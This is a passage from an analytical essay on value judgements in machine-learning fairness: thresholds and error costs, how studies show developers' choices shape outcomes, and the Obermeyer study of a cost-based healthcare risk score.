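To train a model, developers also need a loss function, a formula that gives each mistake a penalty. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the total penalty small. The most obvious formula gives every wrong prediction the same penalty, so it treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, even though it looks neutral. In groups A and B, flagging only the high scorers gives correct predictions for 70% of people, and flagging everybody gives correct predictions for 44%. A team that wants the most correct predictions will flag only the high scorers, even if the outcome is a disease that is deadly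 when missed and cheap to check for.

According to Sterkenburg, the philosopher Koray Karaca holds that social values enter mainly when developers penalise false positives and false negatives differently, and that equal penalties serve only accuracy. Sterkenburg replies that the evidence doesn't require equal penalties either. His reply seems right for any system that makes decisions about people, since choosing equal penalties is also a judgement about how serious each error is.

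Some of the choices open to developers are not moral ones. LeCun's team measured error by squared differences rather than by counting mistakes because their training method needed a smooth formula. Such a choice matters for fairness only if it changes whom the errors affect, which developers can check by comparing the results for each group.

### The fairness measure

Dolata and colleagues observe that designers must choose a fairness measure with little guidance. Johnson points out that both sides of the argument over COMPAS used Rudner's reasoning, because they weighed how serious different mistakes would be. Those who wanted equal false positive rates thought that wrongly labelling Black defendants as dangerous was a particularly serious error. Defenders of the tool replied that judges without it would probably be more biased.

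The available evidence can sometimes narrow the choice of fairness measure. James Johndrow and Kristian Lum, two statisticians whose work Johnson discusses, designed a method that makes predictions of reoffending independent of race. They chose statistical parity because nobody has data on actual crime, and rearrest is an imperfect substitute that reflects bias against Black people. This is a good reason to distrust measures such as the false positive rate, which analysts must calculate from the same arrest records. It does not prove that the true rates of reoffending are equal across races, and Johndrow and Lum left the final judgement to "policymakers and ethicists".

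Johnson adds that a fairness measure that works for race may not work for other groups. Women commit fewer crimes than men overall, so a tool that had to flag equal shares of both would treat many women as riskier than they are. A developer who wants to protect several groups may therefore need a separate argument for each.

### The threshold

The costs of error enter an algorithm most openly through its threshold, and a short calculation gives the threshold with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a person has the outcome, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative. Correct decisions have zero cost.

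If the system flags the person, the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If the system does not flag them, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when:

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN). The system should therefore act when:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) sets out the general rule applied here, that a rational decision-maker chooses the action with the highest expected value. The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. Everyone in groups A and B scores at least 0.3, so a threshold of 0.2 flags them all.

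| | A, threshold 0.5 | B, threshold 0.5 | A, threshold 0.2 | B, threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 9.7% | 100% | 100% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| False discovery rate | 30% | 30% | 50% | 62% |
| False positive share | 15% | 6% | 50% | 62% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate is about 20 percentage points higher in group A than in group B. At 0.2 that gap disappears, but the false discovery rates, which were equal at 0.5, differ by 12 points. Lowering the threshold also raises the number of people wrongly flagged from 15 to 50 in A and from 6 to 62 in B. The scores are the same at both thresholds, but an observer comparing the number of wrongful flags would say that the system burdens A more at 0.5 and B more at 0.2.

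Flagging everyone follows from the stated weights for each type of error, though it may look careless. If a false positive counts as one unit and a miss as four, flagging everyone adds up to 112 units across both groups, compared with 177 for flagging only the high scorers.

People do not always need to agree on exactly how bad each kind of error is. In this example, any threshold from 0.3 up to just under 0.7 flags the same people, so someone who thinks a miss is half as bad as a false positive and someone who thinks it is twice as bad can accept the same system. Most real models produce a wider range of scores, so smaller disagreements will change who gets flagged.

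The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how bad one kind of error is assumed to be relative to the other. Amsterdam's threshold was 0.56. If the scores were true probabilities, that threshold would be right for a city that considered a needless investigation about 1.3 times as bad as a missed mistake. But an organisation may set its threshold according to how many cases its staff can handle, without anyone comparing the harm of the two errors.

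A harder problem is that the two errors harm different people. A false positive may put a defendant in jail, while a miss may harm a future victim. The harm from each error can also differ between groups. Johnson cites the philosopher Clinton Castro's remark that it is already "disproportionately costly to be black" in American criminal justice. Suppose a false positive is three times as bad as a miss in group A, and the two errors are equally bad in group B. The threshold for A rises to 0.75, so the system flags nobody there while still flagging 20 people in B. Using different thresholds by race would also be disparate treatment under American law. The formula gives the decision with the least expected harm for any values assigned to the errors, but whether an authority may use such values is a legal and moral question.

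### Could developers just report probabilities?

In his reply to Rudner, Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements, but denied that accepting hypotheses is a scientist's job. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. The evidence might be strong enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children. The scientist cannot tell from the hypothesis who will get the vaccine, and so cannot know how serious a mistake would be. Jeffrey proposed that scientists report the probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act, although he did not find this position fully satisfactory.

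The threshold rule seems to suit his proposal because it separates p from the costs, so a developer could supply p and a court could supply the costs. Johnson notes that the manufacturer of COMPAS describes its tool in roughly this way, as an aid to assessment that leaves interpretation and planning to practitioners.

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's objection. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and could be wrong about that too. Defenders of Jeffrey answer that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting anything. Johnson allows that this defence might work better for computers than for people, since a program may come closer to an ideal reasoner who only updates probabilities. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but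 thinks his conclusion still holds for scientists who advise governments, for practical reasons concerning how they communicate their results.

Communication is also a problem for risk tools. The Florida data that Chouldechova analysed contain COMPAS scores as deciles, which rank a defendant against other people on a scale from 1 to 10. A decile is not a probability, so a judge cannot use it directly in the threshold rule. Johnson also cites evidence that risk scores sway judges' rulings, often in ways that widen sentencing disparities. The developers' work therefore still affects decisions that are left to judges.

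Jeffrey's proposal faces a bigger difficulty in machine learning, even if the tool reports perfect probabilities. A probability is always of some outcome, given some information, so developers must choose the target and the data before a model can produce one. In the example above, the same person could score 0.3 or 0.44 depending on whether the model used a parent's imprisonment, and would get a different score if the target were violent offences. A developer could honestly report any of these figures, and Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities does not help in deciding which to calculate.

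A developer could partly meet this objection by reporting several probabilities, for different outcomes and sets of features. That would give courts more control, and it seems worth doing where the data make it possible. But someone would still have to choose the outcomes and features and decide how to label doubtful cases. Jeffrey's division of labour works well for the threshold, which a court can change afterwards, but much less well for the target and the data.

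### Could any algorithm be free of values?

In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 40% of respondents thought computer programs could make decisions free of human bias. Johnson argues that algorithms that affect people cannot do this even in principle, no matter how clever and impartial the engineer is.

Johnson's argument is partly about inductive risk and partly about the fact that any finite set of data is consistent with many general rules. A learning algorithm therefore needs further assumptions to select one, for instance that simpler rules are better. Engineers have to justify those assumptions, and Johnson thinks they will end up appealing to the program's purpose and the setting where people will use it, both of which depend on social and political facts. She also argues that an apparently neutral virtue takes on the values of its surroundings, as she believes simplicity did in the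 Ambien case.

In a draft from December 2025, Sterkenburg accepts that the data leave a gap but denies that moral values must fill it. LeCun's team, for example, designed their network around the fact that a visual pattern useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in another. This knowledge of images gave them reason to expect accurate results. If Johnson demands an ultimate justification for such assumptions, she faces David Hume's problem that nobody can prove the future will resemble the past, which moral values do not solve either.

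Sterkenburg nevertheless agrees that building a real system always involves choices that epistemic reasons do not settle. He also concedes that his analysis deals mainly with the learning procedure, which may not be separable from earlier decisions about the problem and the data. Those earlier decisions and the choice of threshold most obviously affect fairness, and he and Johnson differ little about them.

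His account is more useful for examining a particular system, because it lets people accept that a developer had good evidence for one choice and still ask whose interests determined another. It is compatible with Johnson's main practical proposal, which is to set up ethical review boards for machine learning like those that vet research on human subjects.

### Are an algorithm's values easier to inspect than a judge's?

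In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued that outsiders can sometimes find the values behind an algorithm more easily than those behind a human decision. An employer who turns down an applicant can give a respectable reason afterwards, and may not know the real one. Whoever builds an algorithm has to specify the outcome, the training data and the features, and investigators can examine those choices if the organisation keeps a record of them. Investigators can also change one entry in a person's file and run the model again, which is impossible with a judge's memory of a case.

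Such tests are limited because changing the entry for race may make no difference if the model can infer race from an address. Records show what developers chose more reliably than why they chose it. Sterkenburg distinguishes the reason that motivates a choice from the reasons that would justify it. A politician who owns nursing homes may vote for better care of the elderly to make money, but the policy may still be justified. Similarly, a reviewer can ask whether rearrest is a defensible target without knowing why the developers chose it.

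Kleinberg, Ludwig and their co-authors argued that transparency would depend on laws requiring organisations to keep the relevant records and make them available. The court case that Biddle examines, *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, illustrates how hard transparency can be to obtain. Eric Loomis objected to a judge's use of COMPAS in sentencing him, partly because the manufacturer kept its scoring method as a trade secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed courts to keep using the tool, provided that judges received written warnings about its limitations and did not base a sentence on the score alone. Loomis never found out how the company had weighted the information about him.

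## What studies of developers show

Scoring people requires value judgements, but developers with different values do not necessarily build systems that treat people differently. Two teams might disagree about which errors are worse and still write nearly the same code, because they have the same data, deadline and manager. We need evidence about developers to know whether their values and backgrounds change the systems they build.

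### An experiment with 400 engineers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) describes the most direct test, a field experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Most were university bootcamp students who had worked for 1.2 years on average and did the task as graded homework. Another 60 were more experienced freelancers. Each engineer received data on people's backgrounds and maths scores, and wrote a program to predict the scores of 20,000 other people from the kind of information found on a job application. The scores came from an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers could check all 8.2 million predictions against actual scores. They also tested the programs on pairs of candidates who differed only in gender.

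Some engineers got representative data and others got biased data. In the trial's public registration, also called *Biased Programmers?* (2019), Cowgill and Dell'Acqua describe the biased data as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. A program trained on such people would tend to learn a bigger gap between men and women than really exists. A random draw put each engineer in one of four groups:

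| Group | Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Biased | None | Baseline for comparison |
| Better data | Representative | None | Less bias, and more hours of work |
| Reminder | Biased | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but mostly not because of lower bias |
| Reminder and guidance | Biased | The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting for unrepresentative samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the guidance, but most did not follow it |

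Bias here means that errors tend to go in one direction. A program that underestimates women's scores by five points on average is biased. If it instead scored half the women ten points too high and the rest ten points too low, it would be inaccurate but unbiased. The reminder mostly reduced this second kind of error. The guidance had mixed effects, and engineers who ignored it wrote worse programs than those who received only the reminder. Those who understood it may have been better programmers anyway, so their success does not prove the guidance would help everyone.

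Cowgill and colleagues concluded that biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. But about a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour. Engineers with representative data worked longer and responded more to incentives, such as extra credit for accuracy, presumably because an extra hour's work achieved more. *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, a summary by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, attributes the outcome to data and programmers, with data the larger factor.

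### Did the engineers' backgrounds matter?

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or engineers from minorities wrote less biased code. They also found none for engineers who showed little bias on a psychological test about gender and careers. This counts against the idea that a company can make its algorithms fairer by hiring different programmers.

The evidence is stronger for women than for Black or Latino engineers. Women made up 29% of the engineers, or roughly 116 people, but only about 5% were Black or Latino. That is around 20 people, or five in each experimental group, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The four-page published summary gives the direction of most effects but not their size. The full results are in a 44-page working paper that Cowgill and colleagues first wrote in June 2020. The experiment randomly assigned the data each engineer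 received, but not sex or race, so the men and women may also have differed in experience or training.

Developers' backgrounds did matter in one respect, because errors were correlated within demographic groups, especially by gender. Two men's programs were more likely to go wrong on the same people than a man's and a woman's, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy more than averaging two men's. If two programs have equally large errors with a correlation of r, averaging their predictions multiplies the error variance by (1 + r)/2. This removes 5% of the variance when r is 0.9 and 25% when r is 0.5.

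However, averaging does not remove a bias that both programs share. If each underestimates women by five points, so does the average. Mixed teams improved accuracy in this experiment, which is not the same as treating people more fairly. Press coverage blurred the distinction. The headline of VentureBeat's article, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, contradicts its text, which reports that individual engineers were about equally biased.

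The experiment did not test most of what Dolata and colleagues claimed about developers. They argued that a developer's background may influence which fairness measure they prefer, but the engineers in the experiment did not choose one. Cowgill and colleagues had already fixed the target, the available features and the people to score. They also rewarded accuracy on a representative population, so engineers had the same reason to correct the sample regardless of how much they cared about women. The engineers did not have to set a threshold or decide whether to make the predictions.

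The engineers also could not refuse the biased dataset. In a company, someone chooses the training data, often because it is cheap or already available. The finding that biased data matter more than biased programmers therefore does not clear developers of responsibility, because some of them collected or accepted the data. Cowgill and colleagues caution that many of their results may be specific to the setting they studied.

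### How far can design choices move the result?

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, studied the choices developers make rather than the developers themselves. They used multiverse analysis, a method from psychology that repeats an analysis with every combination of reasonable decisions. Their models predicted which low-income Americans had public health insurance. They listed nine decisions, including whether to leave out race or sex, whether to group ages into bands, what kind of model to use and where to set the threshold. Each decision had two to five options, which gave 61,440 combinations.

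They scored every resulting model on the equalised odds difference. This is the larger of the gap between groups in the true positive rate (one minus the false negative rate) and the gap in the false positive rate. For groups A and B in the worked example, the gaps are about 33 and 20 percentage points, so the measure is 0.33. Zero means the groups have equal rates, and 1 is the worst possible result.

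The models covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Most performed about equally well on a standard measure of predictive success but differed widely in fairness. A team that compared only performance could therefore unknowingly pick a much less fair model than it needed to.

The most important decision was how to split the data into training and test sets, which by itself accounted for 37.5% of the variation in fairness. Its interaction with the threshold accounted for another 31%. Leaving out race or sex accounted for less than 1% by itself, though far more developers would see dropping race as a moral decision than would see splitting a dataset that way.

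Very small groups probably explain part of the range. Simson and colleagues used nine racial categories and reported the largest gap between any two, but the smallest category made up only 0.01% of the training data. If only three people in a group have the outcome, identifying all three instead of none raises that group's true positive rate from 0 to 1. The pattern held when Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five different random seeds, so it didn't depend on one particular split of the data. Still, a measure less sensitive to small groups might have varied less.

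They then tested each model in 28 ways without changing the model. Some tests merged all the minority groups into one, and some used only people from Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the score varied by at least 0.9 across the tests. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 in the original test and a perfect 0 in another. Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of this freedom to choose a test "fairness hacking".

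No developers took part, so these results show how much choices can matter but not why people make them. A developer who accepts the software's default way of dividing the data may change who suffers from the resulting system's errors without expressing any value. This could also help reconcile the results with those of Cowgill and colleagues, since choices that people make out of habit need not vary with their politics or background. But a company that wants to appear fair has a motive to choose a favourable test.

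### From a business goal to a prediction

Developers rarely receive a ready-made target like the maths scores in the experiment. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed a team that had to work one out. One of the two researchers spent six months as a data scientist at a large American company, and the fieldwork included more than 50 interviews. The company's subsidiary, which the researchers call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans. Its managers wanted to improve the quality of these "leads" so that dealers would keep buying them.

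The team replaced this vague goal with a series of narrower questions:

| Question | Why the team moved on |
|---|---|
| Is this a good lead? | Staff had different ideas of quality, but agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business |
| Which dealer would finance this person? | Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved |
| What is this person's credit score? | CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of leads, in ranges that overlapped |
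| Is the score above 500? | Predictions were at best slightly better than a coin toss, and the project stopped |

These questions have different consequences for someone with a score of 480. If CarCorp matched people with dealers, it could send this person to the dealer most likely to lend. If it looked only for scores above 500, it would discard the lead, even if dealers had lent to similar people before. But matching would reproduce the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, whereas the 500 rule might encourage them to consider people they had overlooked. Passi and Barocas do not think either approach is obviously fairer.

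The team never explicitly debated the ethics of the choice. Passi and Barocas concluded that business requirements and the available data influenced the choice much more than the practitioners' moral beliefs did. American law prevented CarCorp from obtaining exact credit scores without people's consent. The team also decided against buying outside data, because it would have had to pay for the data before learning whether they would help.

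This is only one project, which Passi and Barocas chose because the work of defining the problem was especially visible in it, though they saw similar dynamics elsewhere in the company. The model never went into use, so there are no results to compare between groups. The case does show that a team can settle a question about fairness while trying to solve a missing-data problem.

### Who decides in Dutch public bodies

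Technical staff often end up settling questions of fairness in public bodies too, even though these bodies answer to voters. For *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024), Dankloff, Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had worked on algorithms for the Dutch public sector, ten of them in social security. The interviewees mentioned developers 189 times, the officials who would use the systems 107 times, policy-makers 92 times, and the people the systems would affect 22 times.

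Interviewees mentioned developers more often than any other group for every task except using the finished model. Only three interviewees were developers, so this is not just people talking about their own work. One manager relied on technical colleagues to judge errors and bias, and called the decision that a model was good enough "a bit of a grey area". A developer said that the municipality had helped to define the metrics, but that two members of the development team made the final selection.

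Which errors matter most depends on whether a system is meant to catch fraud or to offer help, so decisions about them are not purely technical. An adviser told Dankloff and colleagues that policy-makers struggled to see how open to interpretation even a "true positive" was, since the person flagged might be a fraudster or just someone who could not fill in the forms properly.

Citizens had almost no part in the work. One manager found it hard to collaborate with a citizens' council and wanted to get its members "out of anger mode". Another interviewee complained that citizens had given "a general no to technology instead of asking a targeted question". But a general no can be a reasonable answer when the question is whether to build a system at all, and Selbst and colleagues accuse technical teams of skipping that question.

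Counting mentions is a crude way to measure influence. Dankloff and colleagues acknowledge that a complaint about officials being missing from the development phase still added to the count for officials. Their sample is also small and entirely Dutch, and they recruited some interviewees through others. The interviews are good evidence that developers in these projects had a lot of discretion, but we can't tell from them whether developers with different values used it differently.

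### How practitioners define fairness, and what limits them

Developers who are unsure what fairness means can make only limited use of discretion. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*. Twelve defined fairness as a property of data, such as balance in the training set. Ten defined it by how a model should behave, for example by not letting sensitive attributes influence its decisions. Four described it as an ethical responsibility, and one of them said he had no way to quantify it.

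Most of the practitioners at first confused fairness with accuracy or robustness. One said it was the "first time I hear about fairness", then offered a definition after some discussion and guidance. The final definitions may therefore partly reflect the interviewers' views. Practitioners were sometimes more specific when they described their own experience. An engineer in Ecuador said that a recognition model kept making mistakes on Black people there because its American training data did not match the local population.

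Boufaied and colleagues report that teams often gave fairness a lower priority than performance, deadlines and missing features. None of the last 14 participants described a formal technique when asked how they promoted fairness, and one relied on "just data observation". Twenty of the 26 participants had five years' experience or less, and most worked in small teams, so large companies with specialist staff may do better.

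Specialists, however, face their own difficulties. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Their colleagues generally supported responsible AI. But the companies put product launches first and rewarded measurable results, which made it hard to show the value of preventing harm. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on. Ali and colleagues cite a separate survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

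Ethics staff had no formal power, so they had to persuade others, and those who objected to a product took a personal risk. Ali and colleagues found this risk especially damaging for workers from marginalised backgrounds. Developers' backgrounds may therefore affect whether they can safely object to a system, even if they have no effect on the code they write. An experiment in which each engineer works alone on a set task cannot detect this effect.

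Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed may have been unusually dissatisfied, or the people with the worst experiences may have been the least free to talk. Neither this study nor that of Boufaied and colleagues compared the resulting systems, so both studies explain why good intentions might have little effect but don't measure the effect.

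### The values that developers state

Published research gives a more systematic record of what the field rewards. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, analysed 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read more than 3,500 sentences and noted every quality that the papers presented as desirable. The most common were:

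| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

None of the 100 papers mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Sixty-eight percent did not mention any need in society that the work might meet, and only 4% made a rigorous case linking the work to such a need. Two papers mentioned possible harm. The share of papers with an author at a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% ten years later.

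Most of these values are close to the epistemic values on Kuhn's list, and their popularity in papers about methods is not surprising. Someone who has found a faster way to train a model may see no reason to discuss justice. Birhane and colleagues also argue that researchers define the leading values in ways that favour the already powerful, but this conclusion rests on their reading of particular passages rather than on the percentages. Pairs of readers agreed on 87% of their judgements about sentences, but their agreement on which values a paper contained was only moderate after allowing for chance. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) later extended this kind of analysis to abstracts from other parts of computer science, but left open whether the stated values vary with funding or seniority.

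Some companies that build general-purpose language models now publish the values they want those models to have. In the constitution it released for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to be even-handed towards people with different moral and political views, for instance by giving balanced information on contested questions. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, under five headings: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Fairness is not one of them. Outsiders can hold a company to published values more easily than to unwritten intentions. However, being even-handed in conversation is different from treating groups equally in decisions, because a model could describe both sides of a political dispute fairly and still rank equally qualified job applicants differently by race.

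## Healthcare triage: choosing what to predict

CarCorp's team struggled to turn "a good lead" into something a model could predict. Developers of healthcare software face the same difficulty with "a patient who needs extra help". The developers of one widely used American product chose to predict patients' medical costs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the product's scores, inputs and target variable, along with records of the patients' later health. Outsiders rarely get all of this data for a commercial system, and it allowed the researchers to trace an unfair result to the decision to predict costs.

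### A programme for patients with complex needs

The study took place at a large academic hospital with a care-management programme, which gives people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so the hospital used a risk score to decide whom to consider. It automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent their primary care doctor further information and asked whether the patient would benefit from the programme.

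Obermeyer and colleagues used records from 2013 to 2015 to compare 6,079 insured patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white. The software used a year of insurance claims to predict each person's total medical costs in the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so in effect they had to be sicker to qualify. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

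### Calibrated for cost but not for health

The score looked fair when measured against its own target, cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore close to calibrated for cost: a given score corresponded to about the same spending in both groups.

A score that predicts cost perfectly can still be wrong about health. Suppose a health system spends $10,000 a year per condition on white patients and $8,000 on Black patients. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five both cost $40,000, so they get the same score. If the programme takes everyone predicted to cost at least $40,000, it takes the white patient but not a Black patient with four conditions, who costs $32,000. This happens even if the model is not given anyone's race, because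 past spending already reflects the difference.

In the hospital's data, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Comparing average spending alone would have hidden this gap, because Black patients cost 12% more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540). But they also had 58% more chronic conditions on average (1.9 against 1.2).

The type of care differed too. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients may lack transport, childcare or time off work, even with insurance. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients distrust the health system because of past abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.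 In a randomised trial in Oakland, Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Researchers cannot tell from the hospital's records how much each reason contributed.

The case also complicates the view that calibration is a universal requirement of fairness. The cost score was roughly calibrated across racial groups. Anyone who defends calibration still has to specify which outcome the score should be calibrated for, and that depends on the programme's purpose.

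### How much difference the target made

Obermeyer and colleagues first estimated the gap with a simulation. They replaced white patients just above the threshold with Black patients just below it whenever the Black patients had more chronic conditions, and stopped when patients on either side of the threshold were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

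This simulation used the patients' actual conditions, which working software has to predict. The 46.5% therefore shows how far the score was from treating equally ill people equally, but better software might not reach that figure.

In a later, more realistic experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models had the same inputs, again without race, and differed only in the target they predicted. One target was "avoidable costs", which are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

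| Target | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. Yet each model was reasonably good at finding patients who ranked high on the other two measures, so a developer who checked only predictive quality would have had little reason to question the target.

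Avoidable costs are also a financial target, but predicting them raised the share of Black patients by half, so the problem was not simply the use of money as a measure. The share probably rose because avoidable costs leave out the planned surgery and specialist care that Black patients received less of.

Choosing a health target makes a model worse at finding the most expensive patients. The patients whom the chronic-conditions model ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-costs model. An insurer that wants to focus on its most expensive patients therefore has a reason to prefer the total-costs model. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was a reasonable choice, since the programme aims partly to save money. But they point out that such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase spending on things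 like primary care. Total cost may therefore be a poor target even for saving money.

None of the three targets measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Hospitals assume that the people with the greatest needs benefit most, but the study did not test this. A count of recorded conditions also leaves out illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. If the people with the least access to care have more undiagnosed illness, a model trained on diagnoses will also underestimate their needs.

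Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem label bias, where the label is the recorded value of the target. Obermeyer and colleagues give examples from other fields. Hiring software may learn to predict supervisors' ratings, which can reflect prejudice, and credit scores predict outcomes that depend on income, which is affected by unequal pay.

### The manufacturer's response

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried changing only the model's target, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

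The paper does not name the company, but Senator Ron Wyden (2024) identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth about the product, Impact Pro. Government Technology reported that the regulators told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, they considered the results unlawful "whether intentional or not".

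UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost". This was true, but the researchers had objected that cost was the wrong thing to predict. The company also argued that the score was only one of several pieces of information, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, similarly asked whether the fault lay with the tool or with the way one hospital used it. The manufacturer's own replication found the same mismatch between scores and illness in national data, so the mismatch was not limited to one hospital, but the replication does not show how other hospitals used the scores.

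There is little public evidence of what happened to patients afterwards. The 84% reduction came from an experiment on existing records, and Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include the improvement in a future version of the product. When Obermeyer appeared before a Senate committee in February 2024, Wyden still cited the tool as an example of racial bias in healthcare AI.

### Did doctors correct the score?

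Obermeyer and colleagues were able to test UnitedHealth's argument about doctors, because they knew who had actually joined the programme at the hospital. They compared this group with groups of the same size that they selected by other rules:

| How patients enter the programme | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, with doctors' decisions | 19.2% | 3.3% |
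| At random among people with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among people with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

They concluded that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even this may overstate the correction, since they found no statistically significant difference between the 19.2% and the 18.3% expected under random selection. The patients the doctors selected also had no more chronic conditions than randomly chosen patients with similar scores.

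Doctors may have had good reasons that do not appear in the data, such as knowing which patients would use the help. Eligibility rules also restricted their choices, for example by excluding people in nursing homes. Still, the doctors' choices did not make up for the biased score. A model that predicted health would have done much more to help sick Black patients, even if the hospital had used it only to choose among people with similar cost scores.

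### A social diagnosis and a technical repair

The case is strong evidence that social factors help determine how fairly an algorithm treats people. An accurate prediction led to an unfair allocation because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Nobody could have discovered this by checking the code or the accuracy of the cost predictions. The researchers had to suspect that Black and white patients with the same spending were not equally ill, and then compare the scores with medical records. Health researchers had known about this difference for at least two decades.

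The repair, by contrast, was largely technical. It required a new target to predict, but no new statistical method or change in anyone's attitudes. In a news article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Obermeyer said that rerunning an algorithm with another variable is easy, but "the hard part is: what is that other variable?" Choosing that variable takes knowledge of medicine and of how people get care.

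In the same article, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin attributed the difficulty partly to designers' lack of diversity and of training in the social context of their work. The study supports her point about training better than the one about diversity, because it contains no information about who built the product.

Statistical measures may help developers identify a biased label. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) developed AEquity, which estimates how much data a model would need to learn the patterns in each group. If the estimates differ for Black and white patients whom a label marks as high-risk, the label may select different kinds of people in each group. In a sample of 1,024 patients, the estimates differed significantly when the label was total cost, but not when it was active chronic conditions.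 Developers using AEquity would therefore have had a reason to avoid total cost as the label.

However, Gulamali and colleagues already knew which label the earlier study had criticised. Their method also compares only the labels and groups that an analyst supplies. A company could not have used it to choose chronic conditions as the label if it had only billing totals, or to find a racial gap if it had not recorded race.

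Changing what the algorithm predicts can give more Black patients a place in the programme, but it does not remove the reasons they received less care.

### Ranking patients for ventilators

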